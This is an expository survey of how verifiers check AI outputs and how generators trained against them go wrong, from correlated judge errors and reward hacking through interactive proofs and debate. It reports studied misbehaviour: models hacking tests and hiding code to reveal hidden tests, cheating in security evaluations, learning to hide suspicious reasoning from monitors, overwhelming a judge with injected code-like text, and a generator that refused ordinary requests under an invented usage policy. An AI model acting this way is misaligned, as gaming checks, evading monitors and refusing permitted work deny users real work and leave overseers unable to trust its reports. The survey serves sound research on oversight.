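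The researchers checked how the three language models had judged the items behind Jev's 84 most confident errors on graded scales. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. Human disagreement may again explain part of this overlap, because the human raters had not been unanimous on most of the items Jev got confidently wrong. The overlap remained with higher reasoning effort and with more expensive models from the same three companies.

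Such overlap limits what a *cascade* can achieve. In a cascade, a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to an expensive one. The cascade can be more accurate than the expensive judge alone only if the cheap judge is right on some of the cases it keeps that the expensive one would get wrong. Even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the confidence threshold with hindsight, the best cascade with the inexpensive language models as the second stage was only 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. Cascades did save money, often more than half the cost of the best language model. Majority votes among the judges were not clearly more accurate than the best single judge.

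### When combining weak verifiers helps

The results so far mostly concern panels whose members have equal votes or similar abilities. Weaver, a system by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, combines many weak verifiers and gives more weight to the better ones. In their main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 reward models and language-model judges scored the answers. The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

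| Method of choosing an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common final answer | 72.2% |
| Single leading reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver first converts the scores into accept-or-reject verdicts and discards the least reliable verifiers. It then has to estimate how accurate each remaining verifier is, with very few labelled answers. It does this from the verifiers' agreement with one another. Let $p$ be the base rate, and let $T_i$ and $F_i$ be the true and false positive rates of verifier $i$. If any two verifiers make independent errors once it is given whether the answer is correct, then

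$$P(i \text{ accepts}) = pT_i + (1-p)F_i$$

$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ both accept}) = pT_iT_j + (1-p)F_iF_j$$

The system computes the left-hand sides by counting verdicts and estimates $p$ from a labelled sample of about 1% of the questions. With three or more verifiers, there are at least as many equations as unknown error rates, and Weaver searches for the rates that best fit the equations. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by $T_i/F_i$, so verifiers that distinguish right answers from wrong ones well have more influence.

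The weak point is the assumption that verifiers make errors independently. Take an answer with a 5% chance of being correct and two verifiers that each have $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.2$. One approval raises the chance to 19%, and two independent approvals raise it to 52%. If the second verifier always repeats the first one's verdict, the chance stays at 19%, but the formula still gives 52%. Shared mistakes also distort the estimated error rates, because the equations count the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the gains shrank as they added verifiers, and attributed this to shared errors on hard questions.

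Kohli also tried weighting the judges and found that it closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, except with one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse on another. There was little reason to weight one judge much more than another, because their accuracies on the main dataset ranged only from 64% to 72%, while the success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by up to 37.5 points. Weaver also needed to find only one correct answer among 100 candidates, so it could misjudge many of the others and still succeed, whereas Kohli's panel had to give the right verdict on every item. Weighting is therefore most likely to help when the verifiers vary widely in quality, their errors differ, and the generator has produced at least one correct answer. Weaver had trouble selecting correct answers on a set of very hard olympiad problems where few of the candidates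 were correct.

Running dozens of verifiers on every answer takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a model with about 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. It kept more than 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used less than a thousandth of the computation Weaver needs for verification. Like the full system, it inherits any mistakes the original verifiers shared.

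A developer who wants to add a verifier should therefore measure which of the generator's errors it catches, as well as how many. Suppose the current verifier accepts 20% of wrong outputs, and the new system will approve only outputs that both verifiers accept. One candidate accepts 10% of wrong outputs, all of which the current verifier also accepts, so 10% still get through. Another accepts 30%, but its errors are independent of the current verifier's, so only 6% get through. If both candidates accept the same correct outputs, the second is the better addition, even though it catches fewer errors on its own.

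## What happens when a generator is trained to satisfy its verifier?

Measurements of which errors a verifier catches stay valid only while the generator keeps making the same kinds of errors. This holds if the verifier only filters finished outputs. Reinforcement learning, however, uses the verifier's scores to update the generator's weights, which changes the kinds of errors it makes.

### The training loop

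In a widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), each round has five steps:

1. The generator writes several answers to one question.
2. The verifier gives each answer a score $r_i$.
3. The training software compares each score with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

4. It adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive $A_i$ become likelier and answers with a negative $A_i$ become less likely.
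5. The changed generator starts the next round.

Suppose the verifier gives two of eight answers a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. One of the two is correct, and the other contains an error that the verifier missed. Both get an advantage of $A_i = 1.73$, so training reinforces the error as strongly as the correct answer. Best-of-N selection uses the same scores but leaves the generator unchanged, so a missed error doesn't affect its answers to the next question.

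Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when accepted errors crowd out correct answers. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the scores come from automated checks.) Let $a$ be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, and $h$ the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is 1 minus the precision. Outputs are correct ($C$), wrong but accepted ($E$) or rejected ($R$). For each kind, let $s$ be the gradient of its log-probability, the direction in which a change to the weights makes that kind likelier fastest. If the verifier accepts every correct answer and training proceeds in tiny, exact steps, then

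$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{h}{1-h} = a(1-a)\left[(s_E-s_C)\cdot(s_C-s_R) + h\,\lVert s_E-s_C\rVert^2\right]$$

Accepted errors become more common relative to correct answers whenever the bracket is positive. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected answers favour accepted errors even more. The second term is never negative and grows with $h$, so accepted errors tend to reinforce themselves as they become common.

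In the simplest case, the generator has only three possible outputs, one of each kind, and a separate adjustable weight for each. The bracket then equals $2h - 1$, so accepted errors increase relative to correct answers only if they already outnumber them. This protection doesn't extend to a language model, because all its outputs depend on the same weights. A trick that passes on every question, such as returning whatever value the test expects, is reinforced by every question, while a correct solution to one problem may help little with the next.

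Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepts and 40% wrong answers that it rejects. The verifier's false positive rate on this mixture is 43%. After 20 rounds of training with the verifier, it accepted 99.4% of the model's outputs, but only 2.2% were correct. The false positive rate was now over 99%, although the verifier was unchanged. The hint made the shortcut unusually easy to find, so the size of the effect is not typical. But training a generator can change the verifier's false positive rate, just as switching to another generator does.

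A developer who sees only the training record cannot be sure of noticing when the verifier accepts wrong answers. Moya and colleagues prove that the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct, because the verifier's scores would be the same. Any guarantee of detecting these errors therefore requires information about correctness from outside the record.

### Over-optimising a learned score

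*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this effect. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the generator to score well with it. Collecting enough human judgments to measure the results precisely was too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then trained the generator to score well with a proxy, and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

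The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the generator's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at $d^\star = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d^\star$, and is back at its starting level by about $2.7\,d^\star$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the peak came later and higher. A penalty for moving too far from the original generator had the same effect as stopping early.

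Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may reward length itself, and the generator will keep lengthening its answers after extra length has stopped improving them. More training data delays the problem, but only modestly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so each doubling of the data adds a little less than the one before.

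A flawed learned score also affected ChatGPT, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026). To give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI built a reward model that happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models mentioned these creatures more often, and OpenAI used some of their outputs to train newer models, which then did the same.

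### Exploiting tests and graders

Tests and grading software have gaps too, and exploiting them for a high score without doing the intended task is called *reward hacking*. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found so much reward hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not robustly measure the model's ability. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating attempts were counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. In some attempts, the model hid code in an intermediate submission that revealed a task's hidden tests.

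Every model tested for *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also tried to cheat on some tasks. The tests measured computer security skills by asking models to break into a simulated system within stated limits. When AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter. Other comparisons in Rogero's survey give conflicting results on whether ability increases cheating.

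Instructions don't reliably prevent reward hacking. In METR's June 2025 results, which Rogero reproduces, it occurred in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt also asked the model not to cheat, and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer had probably intended.

These are tests of finished models, so they don't show which behaviour training reinforced. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines training data instead. It looks at a public collection of solutions to software problems, each kept because it passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of them with the reference fixes by running the code, and a model that reviewed the differences classified 6.9% of the solutions as wrong. One of these skipped the exact case that the test examined, and another detected the test's random numbers and looked up the answers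 in a table.

Rajan also asked models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed but behaved differently from the reference on 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Some of those differences may be harmless, since Sonnet 5.5 found a patch that differed on an input described in the problem for only 21.8% of the tasks.

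When no test exists, developers often have a model grade answers against a *rubric*, a list of criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, gpt-oss-120B. Every 25 steps, they had a panel of three models from other companies or generations check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met, and counted how many all three rejected.

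| Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger grader | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred statements the answer did not contain, or accepted something that was merely on the right topic.

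Using a stronger grader did not make up for an incomplete rubric. After a generator was trained with the stronger grader on medical questions, the panel preferred it to the original on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without the rubric. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. The trained generator's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate.

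### DeepSeekMath-V2: verifying the verifier's criticisms

A mathematical proof in ordinary language has no test suite, and a correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning behind it is sound. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier to grade such proofs, then used it to train a model to write them.

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with small errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier had to list a proof's faults and then give a score $s'$. If the experts' score was $s$, it earned

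$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward also had a gap, because a verifier could earn it by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults. Mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers trained a *meta-verifier* on these grades to judge whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the proof scores stayed equally accurate. But those grades came from the meta-verifier, which the verifier was trained to satisfy, so they are weaker evidence of improvement than new grades from mathematicians.

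The generator came next. When asked to write and assess a proof in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers therefore made it submit a self-assessment with every proof and rewarded both:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}$$

Here $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{self}}$ measures how closely the generator's score for its own proof matches the verifier's, multiplied by a grade for the criticisms in the self-assessment. If those criticisms get full marks, the rewards are:

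| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator receives a higher reward for admitting a failure than for denying it, and the highest reward for fixing the proof. However, its honesty is judged by whether it agrees with the verifier. If the verifier overlooks a fatal error and scores the proof 1, the generator receives 1.00 for calling the proof complete and at most 0.76 for reporting the error.

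As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers ran many independent analyses of each new proof instead of having experts label every one. The meta-verifier ran several checks on each analysis that reported a fault. If it confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, that score became the label. If it confirmed no reported fault, the label was 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

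Repeated analysis works well on faults that are easy to miss. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a fault, 64 independent analyses all miss it about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier never recognises that kind of fault, all 64 miss it, the proof gets the label 1, and the next verifier learns to accept it. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figures.

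For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, analysed each 64 times, and used the criticisms to revise the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These grades are strong evidence that the training improved real proofs, because the graders were not part of the training loop. A separate comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is less convincing, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs.

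Outside judgment was thus used in the original proof scores, the grades for criticisms, the checks on automatic labels and the final marking. Even expert labels contain mistakes. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had models reject a proof if any of several checks found a flaw. They reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected and human graders had passed, and found nine contained critical errors the graders had overlooked. They also estimated that DeepSeek's method needs at least thousands of model calls for a single olympiad problem.

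### Remedies and their costs

The easiest precaution is to isolate the generator from the verifier. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the verifier rebuilds each program from its source and runs it under an account that can't read the expected outputs. It also uses altered versions of public tests, so that memorised answers fail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar isolation during training. It also describes a model that checks passing submissions for reward hacking, and any submission where it detects hacking gets a reward of zero.

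A generator can learn the gaps in its tests even when they are hidden, because each reward reveals something about what the tests accept. A developer therefore also needs tests that never affect the reward. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents tests of individual features and holds back others that combine those features as a real user would. Leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the held-back ones, and the drop was larger for smaller models.

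Good tests take work to write. According to Rajan, the maintainers of one coding benchmark spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, about 50 minutes each. Afterwards, his attacks still revealed exploitable tests in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Having models write the repairs takes less human work but is unreliable, since 61.9% of their new tests rejected the correct reference fix. Running each new test on that fix catches this particular fault with little effort.

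Developers can also update a learned verifier with new labels as the generator changes. Suppose training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that this adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. At the distance where the gold score from a single run would peak, ten stages would more than triple the gain. The formula must fail, though, if the stages become too short.

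The new labels have to come from a better source than the old verifier. In an experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, training a generator against a fixed reward model reduced the reward its programs earned when run by 90%, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Refitting the reward model with results from running 10% of the programs kept the real reward six times higher, and worked better than spending the same budget on labels from a language-model judge. Moya and colleagues restored correctness in their digit experiment to 95.2% by auditing a quarter of the accepted answers, but their audits were always right, unlike human audits.

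A developer who keeps a verifier out of training can use it to notice trouble. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel served this purpose, but it required three calls to leading models for every criterion at every checkpoint. They also found a cheaper warning sign, the difference between the probabilities the generator assigned to the same answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. The difference shrinks as the generator learns the rubric, and with the weak grader it stopped shrinking roughly when the panel's scores peaked. This is consistent with Moya and colleagues' proof, which rules out a guarantee but not a signal that often works.

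Programs are harder to fool with words than learned judges are. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent in training learned to insert increasingly complicated code-like text into its actions, which overwhelmed a language-model judge and made it accept failures. Adding a style check stopped this. A program can't be overwhelmed this way, but it can still have a bad specification, as in Moya and colleagues' experiment, where the specification covered only the last two digits.

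### Does separation survive training?

A generator and a verifier can have different weights, developers and contexts and still lose their independence if the generator is trained on the verifier's scores. Training pushes the generator towards errors the verifier misses, so error rates measured before training no longer show how many errors will get through. This leaves open whether other verifiers stay independent of the generator.

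In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120B score answers to general requests and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it. Some judges gave a score directly, while others learned to reason first by copying gpt-oss-120B's reasoning. The team then trained generators to score well with these judges and used gpt-oss-120B to evaluate the results.

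Generators trained against the direct judges eventually got top scores from them and poor ones from gpt-oss-120B. Those trained against the reasoning judges also got very high scores from gpt-oss-120B, but reading the answers showed that one of these generators, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. Rewriting gpt-oss-120B's instructions to warn against this pattern did not help.

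The same trick worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the generator's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The generator, a small model that refused to write, therefore ranked above several leading models. Generators based on two other models did not do as well on this benchmark, so a trick learned from one judge can work on another but does not always. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, for example, recognised many of the weak grader's mistakes.

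Accuracy on fixed examples did not predict how the judges would work in training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120B, a 14-billion-parameter direct judge scored 87.8, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge behind the refusals scored 85.9. Before relying on a judge for training, a developer should therefore train a generator against it and have people read the highest-scoring outputs. The reasoning judges also needed as many processors as the training itself.

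Monitoring can fail in the same way. Rogero cites 2025 OpenAI research in which penalising models for suspicious reasoning taught some of them to hide it while they continued to cheat. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding this kind of training on the model's reasoning, and regards GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly obvious cheating as a sign that worse tendencies would also have been noticed. METR says it could become more worried if later models cheat much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Outside evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to rule this out, because testing a finished model would not be enough.

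## Can a weaker verifier check a stronger generator?

Training against a verifier goes wrong when there are errors the verifier always misses, because the generator can learn to make them. Some verifiers have a chance of catching any error. One of the simplest is a test for matrix multiplication that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, which also takes far less computation than the multiplication it checks.

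### Freivalds' test

Suppose a generator multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ and returns the answer $C$. The verifier picks a vector $r$ of random zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $C$ is correct, the two always match. Take this wrong answer, in which the bottom-right entry of $C$ should be 8:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&9\end{pmatrix}$$

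There are four possible vectors, and two of them expose the error.

| $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | reject |

*Lecture 13* (Rao, 2023) proves that a wrong product of any size passes at most half the time. Let $D = AB - C$, and let $d_{ij}$ be a nonzero entry of $D$. Coordinate $i$ of $Dr$ is $d_{ij}r_j$ plus terms that don't involve $r_j$. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two values of $r_j$ can make the coordinate zero, and each value has probability 1/2.

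A wrong product therefore passes $k$ independent rounds with probability at most $2^{-k}$, which is below one in a million after 20 rounds. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the schoolbook method needs $10^{12}$ multiplications, while 20 rounds of the test need at most $6 \times 10^9$, about 170 times fewer. Faster multiplication methods exist, but the fastest known takes roughly $n^{2.37}$ steps and isn't practical (Thaler, 2023, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*). Each round of the test takes on the order of $n^2$ steps.

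The bound holds for every wrong $C$, whether it comes from a hardware fault or from a generator trying to deceive the verifier, as long as the generator commits to $C$ before $r$ is known. A generator that knew $r$ could put all its errors in columns where $r$ is zero. A developer who reused the same few vectors throughout training would lose the guarantee, because the generator could learn which errors those vectors miss.

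### Interactive proofs

In Freivalds' test, the generator only sends its answer. In an *interactive proof*, the verifier also asks the generator questions. Thaler's example is a business that stores its data with a cloud provider and keeps only a small secret summary. The provider runs a program on the data and reports the result, and the business then sends a series of random challenges. Because the provider can't predict the next challenge, a provider that reports a false result will very likely give an answer that the business can recognise as wrong.

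The *sum-check protocol* shows how this works. Suppose a prover claims that exactly $H$ of the $2^v$ ways to set $v$ yes-or-no variables satisfy a list of conditions. The two sides first turn the conditions into a polynomial $g$ that equals 1 for settings that satisfy them and 0 for other settings. They do all arithmetic modulo a large prime $p$. The claim becomes

$$H=\sum_{x_1\in\{0,1\}}\cdots\sum_{x_v\in\{0,1\}} g(x_1,\dots,x_v)$$

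1. The prover sends a polynomial $s_1$ in one variable, which should be the sum of $g$ over every variable except $x_1$.
2. The verifier checks that $s_1(0)+s_1(1)=H$ and picks a random number $r_1$. The prover now has to show that $s_1(r_1)$ is the correct sum when $x_1 = r_1$.
3. They do the same for each remaining variable, which leaves a claim about the single value $g(r_1,\dots,r_v)$.
4. The verifier computes that value and compares.

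If $H$ is wrong, the true polynomial fails the check in step 2, so the prover has to send a different one. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree on at most $d$ of the $p$ possible inputs, so the random $r_1$ almost always leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. The same happens in each later round, and the last false claim fails when the verifier computes $g$. The verifier accepts a wrong $H$ with probability at most $vd/p$. With 50 variables, $d = 1{,}000$ and a prime near $2^{61}$, that is about two in a hundred trillion, and the verifier runs 50 short rounds instead of counting over more than $10^{15}$ settings.

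If $H=0$, the prover has shown that no setting works. Nobody knows how to write a short certificate for claims of this kind, such as that a large Sudoku has no solution, but a verifier can check them without one by asking the prover questions.

The completeness error is the probability that the verifier rejects a true claim from an honest prover, and the soundness error is the probability that it accepts a false claim from any prover. By convention, each must be at most 1/3, but the exact limit hardly matters because repeating the check can make the errors much smaller. If the honest prover always succeeds, requiring 40 successes in a row reduces a soundness error of 1/3 to less than $10^{-19}$.

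The theorem IP = PSPACE, from around 1990, describes what such proofs can establish. IP contains the yes-or-no questions with an interactive proof whose verifier runs in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. Because the two classes are equal, a fast verifier that can question a prover that has the answer can check any question that needs only moderate memory, however long the computation took. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, the class of questions with short certificates. Thaler explains that the extra power needs randomness as well as interaction. A prover that could predict the questions could write out the whole exchange in advance as an ordinary certificate.

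The theorem limits the verifier's work but not the prover's, which can be exponential. Thaler writes that early designs for general computations would have taken the prover trillions of years even on short programs. Proving has since become efficient enough for practical use, including cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an output. Another drawback is that the proof convinces only the verifier that took part, because a third party who reads the transcript can't tell whether the questions were unpredictable.

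### Models trained to prove each answer

A language model that answers 90% of algebra questions correctly may still be wrong on the one a user has just asked. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training a model to convince a fixed verifier of each answer. They call it a *Self-Proving model*. A person writes the verifier $V$ for one kind of question and proves that its soundness error is at most $s$. The model's *verifiability* is the share of questions, drawn from a distribution $\mu$, on which it gives an answer and then convinces the verifier:

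$$\mathrm{ver}(\theta)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim P_\theta(x)}\left[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after questioning } P_\theta\right]$$

Verifiability is an average, like accuracy, and a model may fail to prove some correct answers. Soundness is a property of the verifier that holds for every question and every model, even one with unlimited computing power and a copy of the verifier's code. If a model's verifiability is $\beta$, at least a fraction $\beta - s$ of its answers is correct.

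A very small $s$ makes approvals reliable even when the generator is usually wrong. In the earlier example of hard problems, a false positive rate of 20% made four in five approvals wrong. With $s = 10^{-6}$, about one approval in 47,000 would be wrong.

For their experiment, Amit and colleagues trained a small model with 6.3 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof is a pair of whole numbers. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, the model can supply −1 and 3, because

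$$(-1)\times 84 + 3\times 30 = 6$$

The verifier checks this sum and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both also divides the sum, which equals 6, so it can't be larger than 6. The soundness error is zero. The false answer 3 divides both numbers, but every such sum is a multiple of 6, so no proof of 3 exists. The false answer 12 fails because it doesn't divide 30.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved |
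|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the verifier's verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The second model was almost always right, but it could prove only about three-fifths of its answers. A user who accepted only proved answers would never accept a wrong one but would discard many correct ones. After training that showed some of the steps Euclid's algorithm takes to reach the proof, the model could prove nearly all of its correct answers. It also proved answers for pairs of numbers that needed more steps than the training examples showed, so it hadn't simply memorised how to carry out those steps.

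A computer can find a greatest common divisor instantly without a language model, so the experiment shows only that models can learn to produce certificates. Each kind of question also needs its own verifier and, so far, its own model. The reinforcement learning method has spread much further. Amit and colleagues regard the now-common practice of training on automatically checked rewards as an implementation of that method. But most of those checks have no proof of soundness.

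### When the verifier also learns

Nobody can write a sound test for whether an explanation is clear or a legal argument is good. *Prover-verifier games*, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, therefore train the verifier as well as the prover. In one version, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, while the prover learns to convince it, sometimes of a correct solution and sometimes of a wrong one. The verifier learns from the wrong solutions which tricks to look for, and the prover has to make its correct solutions easy to distinguish from the wrong ones.

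The theory concerns equilibria, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Under suitable conditions, an equilibrium corresponds to a valid proof system. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts learned verifiers with the hand-written ones that Self-Proving models use. A hand-written verifier's soundness covers every prover, whereas a learned verifier may never reach the equilibrium, and its measured error rate is an average over the tested provers and tasks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* says the main question to ask of any claimed guarantee is whether it limits false acceptance for every strategy or only on average.

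Training a model to be easy to check can also make it less accurate, an effect known as the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the work between two models to avoid this. One solves the problem and stays fixed during training. The other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check. The solutions became easier to follow without a loss of accuracy, but the paper assesses readability only qualitatively, with no tests on human readers. The split also adds a risk that the translator will produce a valid-looking argument that differs from the solver's. The game is designed so that, at equilibrium, the translator's output is both checkable and faithful to the solver's solution.

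### Debate

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it as a safety method in 2018. They proved that if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE, a result similar to IP = PSPACE.

Suppose one debater claims that 1,024 invoices add up to a certain amount and the other denies it. The first debater has to state a total for each half of the invoices. If the overall total is wrong and the two half totals add up to it, at least one half total is also wrong, and the second debater points out which. They then split that half in the same way. After ten rounds they disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can look up. The second debater steers the exchange towards the error, as random questions do in an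 interactive proof.

Real debates are looser than this. Many experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, where one expert argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises the earlier results. When the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see, debate sometimes beat consultancy, because each side could bring out relevant evidence. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tried mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge lacked ability rather than access to a text, and found smaller gains. The comparison can also make debate look better than it is, since a consultant may argue badly for an assigned answer it wouldn't endorse. The 2026 paper itself concludes that debate helps weak judges assign rewards to stronger models.

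Results for human and machine judges now differ. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3%, based on what they already believed, to 57.6% ($p = 0.028$), though they were still wrong about 42% of the time. Consultancy produced no such gain. Weaker language models mostly showed no comparable improvement from debate, and in some settings became less accurate. This is awkward for developers, who mainly want machine judges because people are too slow to score millions of training examples.

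*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is more encouraging about machine judges. The researchers weakened the judge so that it couldn't solve the problems alone, then compared three formats, in which one debater speaks, a second replies, or the first also gets a rebuttal. With a reply but no rebuttal, the second debater easily swayed the weak judge. With a rebuttal, the weak judge seemed to concentrate on the mathematical details, and the trained model came close to the accuracy it reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge. Both judges' verdicts still became less reliable during training, at about the same rate, and the weak judge's were less reliable from the start.

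### Does persuasion beat truth?

The theorem about debate assumes a judge that evaluates the last step correctly. Critics object that a real judge may prefer the more persuasive debater, in which case training would reward persuasion. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that judges' biases undermine the method. Its prompts require the debating models to keep the evidence and conclusion of each turn fixed while following a separate plan for style, so that a change in the verdict when only the style changes can be attributed to presentation.

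The usual reply is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, because the honest debater can point out the manipulation as well as the error. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* supports this to some degree, since it tested whether debate can overcome people's prior beliefs and found that human judges improved. But the reply depends on the judge recognising a good rebuttal, which the weaker models often failed to do. It is also an empirical claim about particular debaters, and could stop being true as they become more persuasive.

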